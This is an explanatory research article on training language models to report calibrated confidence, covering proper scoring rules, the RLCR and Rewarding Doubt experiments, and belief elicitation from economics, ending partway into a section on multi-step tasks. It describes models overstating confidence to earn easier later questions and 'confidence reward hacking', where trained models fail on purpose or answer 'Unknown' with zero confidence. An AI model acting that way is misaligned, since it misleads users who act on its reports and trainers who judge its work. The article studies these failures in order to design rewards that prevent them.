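# Training language models to report calibrated confidence over multi-step interactions

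## Confidence, calibration and proper scoring rules

A language model can report its confidence as a probability, from 0 to 1, that an answer is right or that a task will succeed. Such reports help users decide which answers to check and which to rely on. Researchers have begun to train models to report confidence accurately with reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a high reward. They take the reward from older work on weather forecasting, which used formulas called proper scoring rules. A proper scoring rule computes a reward from a forecast and its outcome, and a forecaster earns the most on average by reporting the probability it believes. This guarantee covers a single report that affects nothing except its own score, but models now make many reports during one task, and people act on them before the task is over.

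Suppose a user asks a model why a program crashes on start-up. The model blames a setting in a configuration file and believes this is correct with probability 0.7. If it reports a confidence of 0.8 or above, the user applies the fix and asks for something routine, such as a test that would catch the same crash. If it reports less than 0.8, he asks for a much harder task, which is to go through the log files and trace what else could be wrong. A trainer scores the confidence report on each of the two answers with a proper scoring rule and adds up the scores. If the conversation ended after the first answer, the model would maximize its expected score by reporting 0.7. But reporting 0.8 lowers its expected score on the first answer only slightly and leads to an easier second question, so the honest report may no longer maximize the expected total.

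### Calibration and resolution

A model is calibrated if, for each probability it reports, the event happens with that frequency. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 0.7 confidence are right. A written answer is already either right or wrong, but *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) argues that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain which, and that the reported probability describes this uncertainty.

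Calibrated confidence is not necessarily useful. Suppose two models each answer the same hundred questions and get sixty right. One reports 0.6 for every answer, while the other reports 0.9 for fifty answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.3 for the other fifty, of which 15 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second model's reports help a user decide which answers to check. Meteorologists have long known that anyone can produce an uninformative forecast of the first kind by quoting the historical average for the date. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, observe that such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, their word for how concentrated a forecast is.

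Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so an overconfident model can be very sharp. Resolution also depends on the outcomes. It measures how far the success rates at different reported confidence levels spread around the overall success rate, and it is zero for a model that always reports 0.6. A good training reward should therefore favour both calibration and resolution.

### Paying for honest probabilities

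In 1956, John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, considered how to pay a weatherman. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the first problem was to motivate the weatherman to reveal his actual subjective probabilities, which "puts a certain requirement on the payoff rule".

The obvious scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the probability she assigned to the outcome that occurs, rewards exaggeration over honesty. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a forecaster who believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 0.7, cloudy with 0.2 and rainy with 0.1. If she reports these probabilities, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, her expected score rises to 0.7.

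A scoring rule is proper if reporting the forecaster's true belief maximizes expected reward, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected reward. For example, a rule that gives a reward of 1 if the outcome the forecaster rated more likely occurs, and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster with a belief of 0.7 gets the same expected reward for reporting 0.6, 0.7 or 0.99, and so has no incentive to report 0.7.

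The Brier reward is strictly proper. Write c for the report and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is 1 − (c − y)². A forecaster whose belief is q expects the answer to be right with probability q, so the expected reward is

q[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − q)[1 − c²] = 1 − q + 2qc − c² = [1 − q(1 − q)] − (c − q)².

The bracket on the right depends only on the belief q. We call it the honest expected score, G(q), because it is the forecaster's expected reward when c = q. The expected reward is then G(q) − (c − q)², which the forecaster can increase only by moving c closer to q. The table shows the expected reward for a belief of 0.7, with the logarithmic reward for comparison.

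| Report | Brier reward if right | Brier reward if wrong | Expected Brier reward | Expected log reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | −∞ |

If a model believes its answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 raises its score by 0.08 when the answer is right and lowers it by 0.32 when the answer is wrong. The expected loss is 0.04, which is (0.9 − 0.7)². Reporting 0.5 has the same expected loss. Published versions of the Brier score differ from this one by a constant or a multiple, and some are penalties to be minimized, but the best report is the same in every version.

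The two models with sixty right answers also score differently under this formula. The one that always reports 0.6 averages 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76, while the one that distinguishes its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones averages 0.85. The difference of 0.09 is the second model's resolution, the mean squared distance of its two success rates from 0.6. For any set of reports, the average Brier reward equals the score from always reporting the overall accuracy, plus resolution, minus the mean squared calibration error.

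The log reward is the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to the actual outcome, which is log c if the answer is right and log(1 − c) if it is wrong. It too is strictly proper. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that it is the negative of the loss that developers minimise when they train language models to predict text. It differs from the Brier reward mainly at the extremes. A forecaster who believes 0.99 and reports 0.999 loses about 0.014 in expected log reward, almost ninety times the loss from an error of the same size around 0.5. Under the Brier reward, the two errors lead to the same expected loss. The log reward therefore suits users who need to tell a rare failure from a very rare one, but its penalty is unlimited for a forecaster who claims certainty and turns out to be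 wrong.

### The shape of G

Both rules can be constructed in the same way, from tangents to a curve G. For the Brier reward, the curve is G(q) = 1 − q + q², where q is the belief. It is a shallow U that falls from 1 at q = 0 to 0.75 at q = 0.5 and rises back to 1 at q = 1. The tangent at the reported value c gives the rewards for that report. Its height at q = 1 is the reward if the answer is right, and its height at q = 0 is the reward if the answer is wrong. For a report of 0.9, these rewards are 0.99 and 0.19, as in the table.

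Each report corresponds to the line that touches the curve at that probability, and a forecaster's expected reward is the height of that line at her true belief. If she believes 0.7 but reports 0.9, her expected reward is 0.75, whereas reporting 0.7 would give her 0.79, the height of the curve. Because the curve bends upward everywhere, each of these lines lies below it except at the point of contact, so she maximizes her expected reward by reporting her true belief. Neyman interprets the gap between the curve and the line as the expected reward lost by misreporting.

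The same argument works for any strictly convex G, meaning a curve that bends upward throughout, so every such curve yields a strictly proper rule. Conversely, every strictly proper rule comes from such a curve, apart from technicalities about infinite rewards. The statistician Leonard Savage set out this representation in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery gave it a rigorous form. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the first general version, for a finite number of outcomes, to McCarthy's 1956 paper.

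Convexity also means that a forecaster can raise her expected reward by gathering information. At 0.5, she expects a Brier reward of 0.75. If she can run a test that will move her to 0.1 or 0.9 with equal chance, she expects 0.91 afterwards. McCarthy had already asked how to pay a weatherman so that he would run the experiments his client would have chosen. For the same reason, an honest forecaster expects a higher reward on easy questions than on hard ones, and the user in the opening conversation chooses easy or hard questions based on what the model reports.

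### What reinforcement learning does with a reward

A language model writes text piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a program computes a reward for each. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make responses that beat the group's average more probable and the others less probable. After many rounds, the model tends to produce whatever has earned reward. Calling a reward an incentive refers only to this effect and leaves open whether the model wants anything.

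The usual reward for training models to reason is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under that rule, "I don't know" scores 0, while a guess with a one-in-twenty chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, so training favours the guess. The reward also doesn't depend on how confidently the model states its answer, so there is no penalty for false certainty.

Damani and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it with the correctness reward on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. On six other sets of questions, accuracy barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, but expected calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. This error is the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy over groups of answers with similar stated confidence.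 A model that claimed certainty about every answer and was wrong 46% of the time would have almost exactly the same error. On the questions it had trained on, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model answered more questions correctly, with accuracy rising by 23 percentage points. The error again matched the share of wrong answers, and the model's stated confidence still did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

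Some leading models still guess often when they don't know the answer, while others rarely do. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%. The firm's page for the benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. A model that guesses less can get a higher net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones, than a model that answers more questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on that page, 68%, but its net score was 46, compared with 54 for Carbon. Carbon had taken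 first place on the benchmark in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). We cannot tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from the reward each company used in training.

### What the guarantee assumes

Replacing the correctness reward with a proper scoring rule introduces a penalty for false certainty. Whether this makes honest reporting the best policy depends on five premises.

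1. The forecaster does not choose the event. G is highest at the edges, so a forecaster who can pick what to forecast will pick something predictable. A model that writes its own answer has this power. Under the Brier reward alone, a deliberately absurd answer with a report of 0 earns 1, whereas an honest attempt at 0.7 earns 0.79 on average. This is confidence reward hacking, and Damani and colleagues counter it by adding a separate reward for being right.

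2. The report does not change the event. McCarthy made this explicit in 1956: Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote his assumption that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence what the forecast is about. A newspaper's forecast of a bank run, to take an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, can send readers to withdraw their money.

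3. The report does not change later rewards. Economists call a reward scheme incentive compatible when honest reporting earns the most in expectation. A strictly proper rule has that property for a myopic forecaster, one who takes into account only the reward for the present report. It carries no such promise for a forecaster who adds up rewards over a whole conversation.

4. Someone observes the outcome, and observes it correctly. Renooij, in *Forecast Verification and the Uncertain Truth*, notes that the Brier score and its relatives take this for granted. Suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict one time in ten. A model that is 0.9 sure of its answer should expect a favourable verdict with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and 0.82 is the report that then earns the most.

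5. The forecaster maximises expected reward. In a contest that gives a prize only to the top score, a bold forecast that happens to come true beats a sound one, and the entrants have reason to exaggerate. Rescaling can do similar damage. Meteorologists often divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have achieved, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that the resulting ratio is generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, though for the Brier score the gain from hedging fades as independent forecasts accumulate. Reinforcement learning, for its part, only approximates maximisation, so a model can end up miscalibrated under a flawless rule.

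Once the model in the opening conversation has written its diagnosis, only the premise about later rewards fails. Suppose the model would have a 0.5 chance of success with the log files and a 0.95 chance with the routine test, and that it reports honestly on whichever it gets. Reporting 0.7 on the diagnosis earns 0.79 on average and leads to the log files, worth another 0.75, for a total of 1.54. Reporting 0.8 earns 0.78 and leads to the routine test, worth about 0.95, for a total of about 1.73. The overstatement therefore lowers the first reward by 0.01 and raises the second by about 0.20. A myopic model would still report 0.7, but a model that maximises the sum reports 0.8, and the user applies a fix that he would have held back under his own rule if the model had reported honestly.

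## Training a model to state its confidence in a single answer

Most training experiments so far cover the simplest case, in which a model gives one answer, reports one confidence and receives one score. The reported confidence does not affect the grader's verdict, and there are no later rewards for it to affect. However, the assumption that a forecaster does not choose the event can fail, because the model writes the answer whose correctness it predicts. A trainer can avoid this problem by training only the confidence report, or by training the answer and the report together with a reward for correct answers large enough that the model never gains by failing on purpose.

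### Rewarding only the confidence report

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trained models to state their confidence without training them to change their answers. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, trained on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. Each round of training has four steps.

1. The model answers a question. From here on the answer is fixed, and nothing in the training rewards or penalises it.
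2. The model reads the question and its own answer and writes a whole number from 0 to 10 as its confidence.
3. A program compares the answer with the reference answers and counts it as right if enough of the words overlap.
4. The program computes a log reward from the confidence and the verdict, and reinforcement learning makes confidence reports that earned a high reward more probable.

An unmodified log reward would be minus infinity for a model that reports 10 and is wrong. The researchers therefore clip the reward by scoring a 10 as if it were 0.999 and a 0 as if it were 0.001. The worst possible reward is then log 0.001, or about −6.9, before they rescale rewards to run from −1 to 1. The penalty is still steep enough that a model gains on average by reporting 10 instead of 9 only if its answer is right with probability above about 0.98.

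The table compares the model before and after this training. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the stated confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. ECE is the expected calibration error.

| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.1% → 63.1% | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
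| MedQA (medical exams, not used in training) | 50.7% → 51.6% | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA (not used in training) | 68.6% → 71.6% | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 |

Before training, the model reported a confidence of 8 or more for almost every answer, but afterwards it used most of the scale. On CommonsenseQA, the calibration error did not improve, though the reported confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. Bani-Harouni and colleagues repeated the training on four other small models, whose calibration error on TriviaQA ended between 0.03 and 0.15.

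The experiment also included a probe, a small separate network that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right. On TriviaQA, the probe had a slightly lower calibration error than the trained reports (0.019 against 0.023), but its error was much higher than the reports' on both unfamiliar sets. This is some evidence that the model had learned more than a peculiarity of trivia questions. The experiment doesn't show how the method compares with reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness, because the baseline was the model before any of this training.

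### Training the answer and the confidence together

Damani and colleagues train both at once, with a method they call RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, and ends with a confidence between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer and computes

reward = y − (c − y)²,

where y is the outcome and c the reported confidence, as before. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one −c². At a confidence of 0.7, these rewards are 0.91 and −0.49. The model writes 32 responses to each question. Unlike in Rewarding Doubt, the reward applies to the whole response, so the same number shapes the reasoning, the answer and the confidence. A further reward encourages the model to keep to the required format.

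The second term is the Brier reward minus a constant, so the model still does best to report its confidence honestly. An honest model that believes its answer is right with probability q has an expected reward of q − q(1 − q) = q². This rises with q, so the model also does best to give the answer it thinks is most likely to be right.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained one version on 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA set with some of the necessary paragraphs removed, and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. They kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers, because mistakes by the automatic checker can make training unstable.

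| Training set | Test questions | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six unfamiliar sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Six unfamiliar sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics sets | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
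| Mathematics | Three mathematics sets | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Five unfamiliar sets | Correctness only | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Five unfamiliar sets | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR reduced calibration error in all four comparisons and changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points. On unfamiliar questions it roughly halved the error, but the remaining average gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.21 or 0.25, is still large. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right, so its probabilities for one question added up to more than 1.

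The comparison is not entirely fair, because the correctness-only model had not been trained to state a confidence and did not write an analysis first. To separate these effects, Damani and colleagues had the correctness-only model write the same analysis and the RLCR model skip it. On HotpotQA, the correctness-only model's error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward. Skipping the analysis also cut the average response from 249 tokens (the units of text a model generates) to 113, so a developer who cares about cost may prefer to omit it.

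They also tested a method similar to Rewarding Doubt on the same questions, applying a Brier reward to only the analysis and confidence of the correctness-only model. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and calibration error fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. The model had probably learned roughly how often it was right overall, but little about which answers to doubt. Rewarding Doubt reached an AUROC of 0.86 on trivia, though the tasks and starting models were different. The researchers suspect that a model fresh from correctness training is a poor starting point because its outputs may have become too uniform.

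### When failing on purpose pays

RLCR needs its correctness term because a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets the maximum Brier reward. When Damani and colleagues dropped the correctness term and applied the Brier reward to the whole response, the model's accuracy fell from 63% to zero. The model wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its calibration was perfect.

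Adding a correctness term to the reward prevents deliberate failure only if the term is large enough relative to the squared-error penalty. If the penalty has weight k, the reward is y − k(c − y)². An honest attempt with probability q of being correct then has an expected reward of q − kq(1 − q), while a deliberate failure with a confidence of 0 earns 0. For a question that the model has a 0.3 chance of getting right, deliberate failure earns more on average when k is above about 1.43.

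- With k = 1, honest effort expects 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09, which beats deliberate failure.
- With k = 2, honest effort expects 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12, and the model does better to fail.

With k = 2, an honest report of 0.3 receives a reward of only 0.02 if the answer is right and −0.18 if it is wrong. The next table gives the expected reward from honest effort at other probabilities of success. The last column replaces the squared error with a log reward of weight 1. Wherever an entry is negative, the model would get a higher expected reward by failing deliberately.

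| Chance of being right | k = 1 | k = 2 | Correctness plus log reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With k = 2, a model that maximises reward would thus try to answer a question correctly only if its chance of being right is above 0.5, and would fail the rest on purpose. With the log reward, the threshold is about 0.65. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) named this behaviour confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They also count an abstention as hacking if the grader marks it wrong. They warn that the selective form, in which a model gives up only on hard questions, is hard to spot because overall accuracy can still rise during training.

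### Three conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards give a model no incentive to do this. In their notation, f(c) is the reward for a right answer reported with confidence c, and g(c) is the reward for a wrong one. They require three properties.

- Interpretability: f rises with c and g falls with c, so that confidence helps a model that is right and hurts a model that is wrong.
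- Proper scoring: for any chance of being right, the honest report earns the most in expectation.
- Best effort: the expected reward of an honest model rises with its chance of being right.

The Brier reward has the first two properties but lacks the third. When the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected score follows the shallow U described earlier, so a model with a 0.3 chance of answering a question correctly can earn more by lowering that chance towards 0.

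Their theorem turns the three properties into a test that is easy to apply. Start with proper scoring. A model with belief q expects q·f(c) + (1 − q)·g(c), and this can peak at c = q only if its slope there is zero. Since that has to hold for every belief, the slopes of f and g must keep a fixed relation at every confidence:

f′(c)/(1 − c) = −g′(c)/c.

This common value, s(c), is the steepness of the reward at c. The slope of the expected reward is then (q − c)·s(c). If s is positive, the expected reward rises until the report reaches q and then falls, so the honest report, q, maximizes it. A positive s also makes f rise and g fall, which gives interpretability. For the squared error with weight k, s is 2k everywhere.

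The reward encourages best effort if an honest model's expected reward, q·f(q) + (1 − q)·g(q), increases with q. Its derivative is f(q) − g(q), because the terms in f′ and g′ cancel by the relation above. A more able model therefore expects a higher reward exactly when a right answer earns a higher reward than a wrong one at the same confidence. Since f rises and g falls with confidence, the gap between them is smallest at the lowest confidence, so the condition only needs to be checked there.

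So a reward has all three properties if the two slopes keep the required relation, s is positive throughout, and a right answer earns at least as much reward as a wrong one when the reported confidence is close to 0. If s is allowed to be zero, the properties hold in a weak form: dishonesty or laziness cannot raise the reward but might not lower it. The theorem shows that these relaxed requirements are also necessary for the weak form. The plain correctness reward has the properties only in this weak form, because its s is zero everywhere.

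With the weighted squared error, a right answer at confidence 0 earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward is safe if k is at most 1. RLCR uses k = 1, the largest safe value. With k = 2, a right answer at confidence 0 earns −1.

The log reward fails the test however small its weight, because the reward for a right answer falls towards minus infinity as the stated confidence approaches 0, and no fixed bonus for correctness can outweigh that. Damani and colleagues had already proved this, and also that any scoring rule with bounded rewards becomes safe once the bonus is large enough. Clipping the stated confidence restores the guarantee if the bonus is large enough for the clip. Tan and colleagues give the log term a weight of about 0.19 and suggest limiting confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203, the range in which this combination is safe. Rewarding Doubt uses a looser clip of 0.001,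 which would require a correctness bonus about 6.9 times the weight of the log term, but it needs no bonus because its answers are fixed before the reward applies.

The same test applies to *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), which extends RLCR by training a model to give several answers at once, each with its own confidence. Every right answer earns 1, and the penalty is the squared error averaged over the answers. With three answers, each squared error has a weight of one third, well inside the safe range. On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, sets of three answers from this model contained 0.77 right answers on average, against 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained with ordinary RLCR. However, the first answer in each set was right 43% of the time, against 55% for the ordinary RLCR model.

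### What models did under unsafe rewards

Damani and colleagues built a guessing game to test whether a model would exploit the log reward. Each round, the game draws one of five options according to hidden probabilities. The model sees up to five earlier draws and predicts the next one. It may also answer −1, which is never right, with a confidence of 0. With so little information, the chance of a correct guess is usually well below 0.65, so under the log reward a model that maximises reward should answer −1 with a confidence of 0 instead of guessing.

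When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 10,000 of these games with correctness plus the log reward, it soon answered −1 in nearly every game, and its accuracy was 0%. With the RLCR reward, it kept guessing, was right 34.4% of the time, and had a calibration error of 0.02.

On HotpotQA, however, the log reward led to no observed hacking. Accuracy was 59.5%, a little below RLCR's 62.1%, and calibration error was 0.07. These test questions kept all the paragraphs needed to answer them, so giving up offers the least advantage on them.

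Tan and colleagues did find hacking on ordinary datasets. Their main model was Qwen2.5-3B, less than half the size, and they reported accuracy separately for easy, medium and hard questions. The table shows their results on a version of HotpotQA in which they randomly removed two paragraphs per question.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
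| Correctness minus squared error (k = 1) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error (k = 2) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log reward | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results roughly match what the theory predicts. The safe reward reduced accuracy very little. With k = 2, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. The log reward, which has a higher dividing line, led to larger losses at every level of difficulty. By the end of training, the model gave replies such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

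Results on other datasets matched the prediction less closely. On DeepMath, a set of difficult math problems, both unsafe combinations reduced accuracy to almost zero, even on easy problems that the correctness-only model solved 53% of the time. On BigMath, an easier set, k = 2 lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point at every difficulty level, even though the model solved only a third of the hard problems and could have gained by giving up on many of them.

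An unsafe reward can look harmless in one experiment and ruin the next. One possible explanation is that training can reinforce only the responses a model happens to write. If the model writes a response such as "Unknown, 0", that response scores above the average of the honest attempts in its group and becomes more probable. A model that always attempts the problem may never produce such a response. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines the outcome, while Damani and colleagues suspect the data and the size of the model.

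A safe reward does not guarantee good training either. Tan and colleagues tried one with an unlimited penalty for confident errors, and the model trained on it reached only 33% accuracy on easy DeepMath problems, against 53% for training on correctness alone. Failing could not have increased the model's reward, so the lower accuracy must have come from the learning process.

The shape of the penalty also influences whether a model ends up overconfident or underconfident when training stops short of the optimum. Safe rewards can differ in whether they penalize a report that is 0.1 too high more or less than one that is 0.1 too low. Tan and colleagues trained three small models with eight rewards ordered by this asymmetry. Models trained with rewards that penalized overconfidence less tended to end up more overconfident than the others. The exception was a model that often broke the required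 format, which distorted its measured accuracy. A developer who expects imperfect training could choose a reward that makes the less harmful error more likely.

### Deciding when to answer

Some trainers want the model to decide whether to answer instead of stating a number. Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed a scheme, which Tan and colleagues connect to their own theorem, in which the grader announces a threshold t. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer scores −3. A model that is 0.7 sure has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 if it answers, so it should abstain, while one that is 0.8 sure has an expected score of 0.2 and should answer. A model is behaviourally calibrated if it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds t, whether or not it states that chance.

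This scheme is another form of confidence reward. Suppose the model first reports a confidence c, and the grader then draws the threshold at random. If the threshold is below c, the grader scores the answer as above. If it is above c, the grader treats the report as an abstention. The model's expected reward is highest when its answer counts at exactly the thresholds below its true chance of being right, so it does best to report that chance. Averaging over all the thresholds gives the expected reward for each report.

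The average reward depends on how often the grader draws each threshold. If the grader draws t with probability density 2(1 − t), which favours low thresholds, the average is the RLCR reward, 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. If the grader draws all thresholds equally often, the average is c for a right answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one, the reward that did badly on DeepMath. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward with the weak form of their three properties is an average of this kind plus constants, where the constant for a right answer is at least as large as the one for a wrong answer.

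Although the two tasks are mathematically equivalent, a model may learn one better than the other. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a simpler abstention reward, which gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for an error. They then asked the model for confidences on HotpotQA and measured a calibration error of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. With a single fixed threshold, a model learns only whether its confidence is above or below that value. A model that learns to abstain on hard questions may also stop practising them.

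Evidence is mixed on whether stating a different threshold in each prompt helps. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cites earlier work by Wu and colleagues in which a model trained this way failed to behave differently at different thresholds, and proposes a new training method to fix this. *I-CALM* (2026) does not train the model further and relies on a prompt that describes the payoffs and asks for truthfulness and humility. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), OpenAI's older GPT-4o abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but it was far too cautious, abstaining half the time at a threshold of about 46% even when its calibrated confidence was 80%.

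### Which questions leave the choice undistorted

Economists ran into the same problem with human subjects. In an experiment on competition by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund, people did sums in groups of four and earned a bonus for correctly guessing their rank. In the version that paid only the group's best performer for the sums, someone with little hope of winning could do badly on purpose, guess last place and collect the bonus.

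In *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, Pęski and Stewart (2026) asked when a researcher can avoid such effects. A subject chooses an action whose payoff depends on something he does not know, such as which answer is correct. The researcher then asks him for an expectation that may depend on his choice, such as the chance that he chose correctly. Pęski and Stewart call the question incentivizable if there is a payment scheme that, whatever the subject believes, makes the honest report his only best report and leaves his best actions unchanged.

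Their central condition is alignment. Write u(a, θ) for the payoff from action a when the true state is θ, and X(a, θ) for the quantity whose expected value the researcher asks about. The question is aligned with the payoff if

X(a, θ) = κ(a) + γ(a)·[u(a, θ) + d(θ)],

where γ(a) is never zero. In words, the researcher may ask about the payoff itself, add something that does not depend on the subject's choice, and change the units. Questions that have nothing to do with the choice, such as tomorrow's weather, also count as aligned. Pęski and Stewart prove that every aligned question is incentivizable. For many common problems they prove the converse too, so that no payment scheme, however clever, can rescue a question that is not aligned.

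Asking a subject for the chance that his answer is right is safe when he earns a fixed amount for a right answer and nothing otherwise, because his expected payoff is that chance multiplied by the fixed amount. The researcher can use a standard lottery. The subject reports a chance r, and the researcher draws a number z between 0 and 1. If r is at least z, the subject wins a prize only if his answer is right. If r is less than z, he wins the prize with probability z.

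With a prize worth 1, an honest subject who is right with probability q has an expected payment of (1 + q²)/2. This rises with q, so the subject still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For any report, the payment averaged over the draw is (1 + R)/2, where R is the RLCR reward. Machine-learning researchers built that reward by adding a squared-error term to a correctness score, but apart from scale and a constant, it equals the average payment from a lottery that economists already use.

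When answers can earn partial credit, rewarding a model's confidence that its answer is exactly right can steer it away from the best answer. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for the exact number and 0.5 for a neighbouring one, and the model assigns probability 0.4 to the number 1 and 0.2 each to 4, 5 and 6. Answering 1 and answering 5 both have an expected credit of 0.4, but 1 has a 0.4 chance of being exactly right and 5 has only a 0.2 chance. A confidence reward that rises with this chance therefore favours 1, and would still do so if 5 had slightly higher expected credit. Pęski and Stewart show that no confidence reward removes this distortion for every belief the model might hold. The grader can avoid it by asking instead for the answer's expected credit, which is always aligned with choosing the best answer, or for how much credit the model expects to lose compared with the best possible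 answer.

A similar conflict arises when a subject completes several tasks, earns a reward for each one, and then reports the chance that his total score passes a cutoff. In Pęski and Stewart's example, the subject answers the same four-option multiple-choice question four times and then reports the chance of scoring at least 1. Suppose he gives one option a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each.

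- If he gives the likeliest answer every time, he expects to get 40% of the test right, but his chance of scoring at least 1 is only 0.4.
- If he gives a different answer each time, he gets exactly 25% right and is certain to score at least 1.

Suppose the researcher pays the subject his fraction of right answers plus the lottery for the belief. The subject then expects to earn 0.40 + 0.58 = 0.98 by repeating his best answer and 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 by spreading his answers. With a larger reward for each task, repeating would earn more in this example, but spreading would still earn more for a subject who finds the four options almost equally likely.

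The conflict arises because the outcomes are linked. If the subject regarded the tasks as independent, doing his best on each would also give him the best chance of passing the cutoff. Language models often face linked tasks. In coding, for example, one wrong assumption can make a program fail several tests. A trainer therefore risks this conflict if she rewards a model for each test its program passes and also scores its stated chance of passing at least eight out of ten. She can avoid the problem by asking for the expected number of passes instead. If she needs the chance of passing at least eight, she can reward the model for that event rather than for each test.

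Some questions about several tasks are safe to ask even though they don't match the total payoff. Pęski and Stewart show that a researcher can safely ask a subject how much he expects his score to improve from the first half of a test to the second. The subject could inflate the improvement by failing early questions on purpose, but each deliberate mistake reduces his payment for the test. He never gains by failing on purpose if the payment for the test is at least as large as the payment for the belief. As with the weight k in RLCR, the payment for the belief must not be too large compared with the payment for the work.

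## Repeated reports about one eventual outcome

A language model working as an agent completes a task in many steps, such as reading files, editing code and running tests, and it can report its confidence at each step before the outcome is known. In the simplest case, every report is about whether the whole task will succeed, and nobody acts on the reports. Under a proper scoring rule, the model then gets its best expected total score by reporting its true confidence at every step, provided the trainer fixes each report's weight in advance.

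### The chance of eventual success

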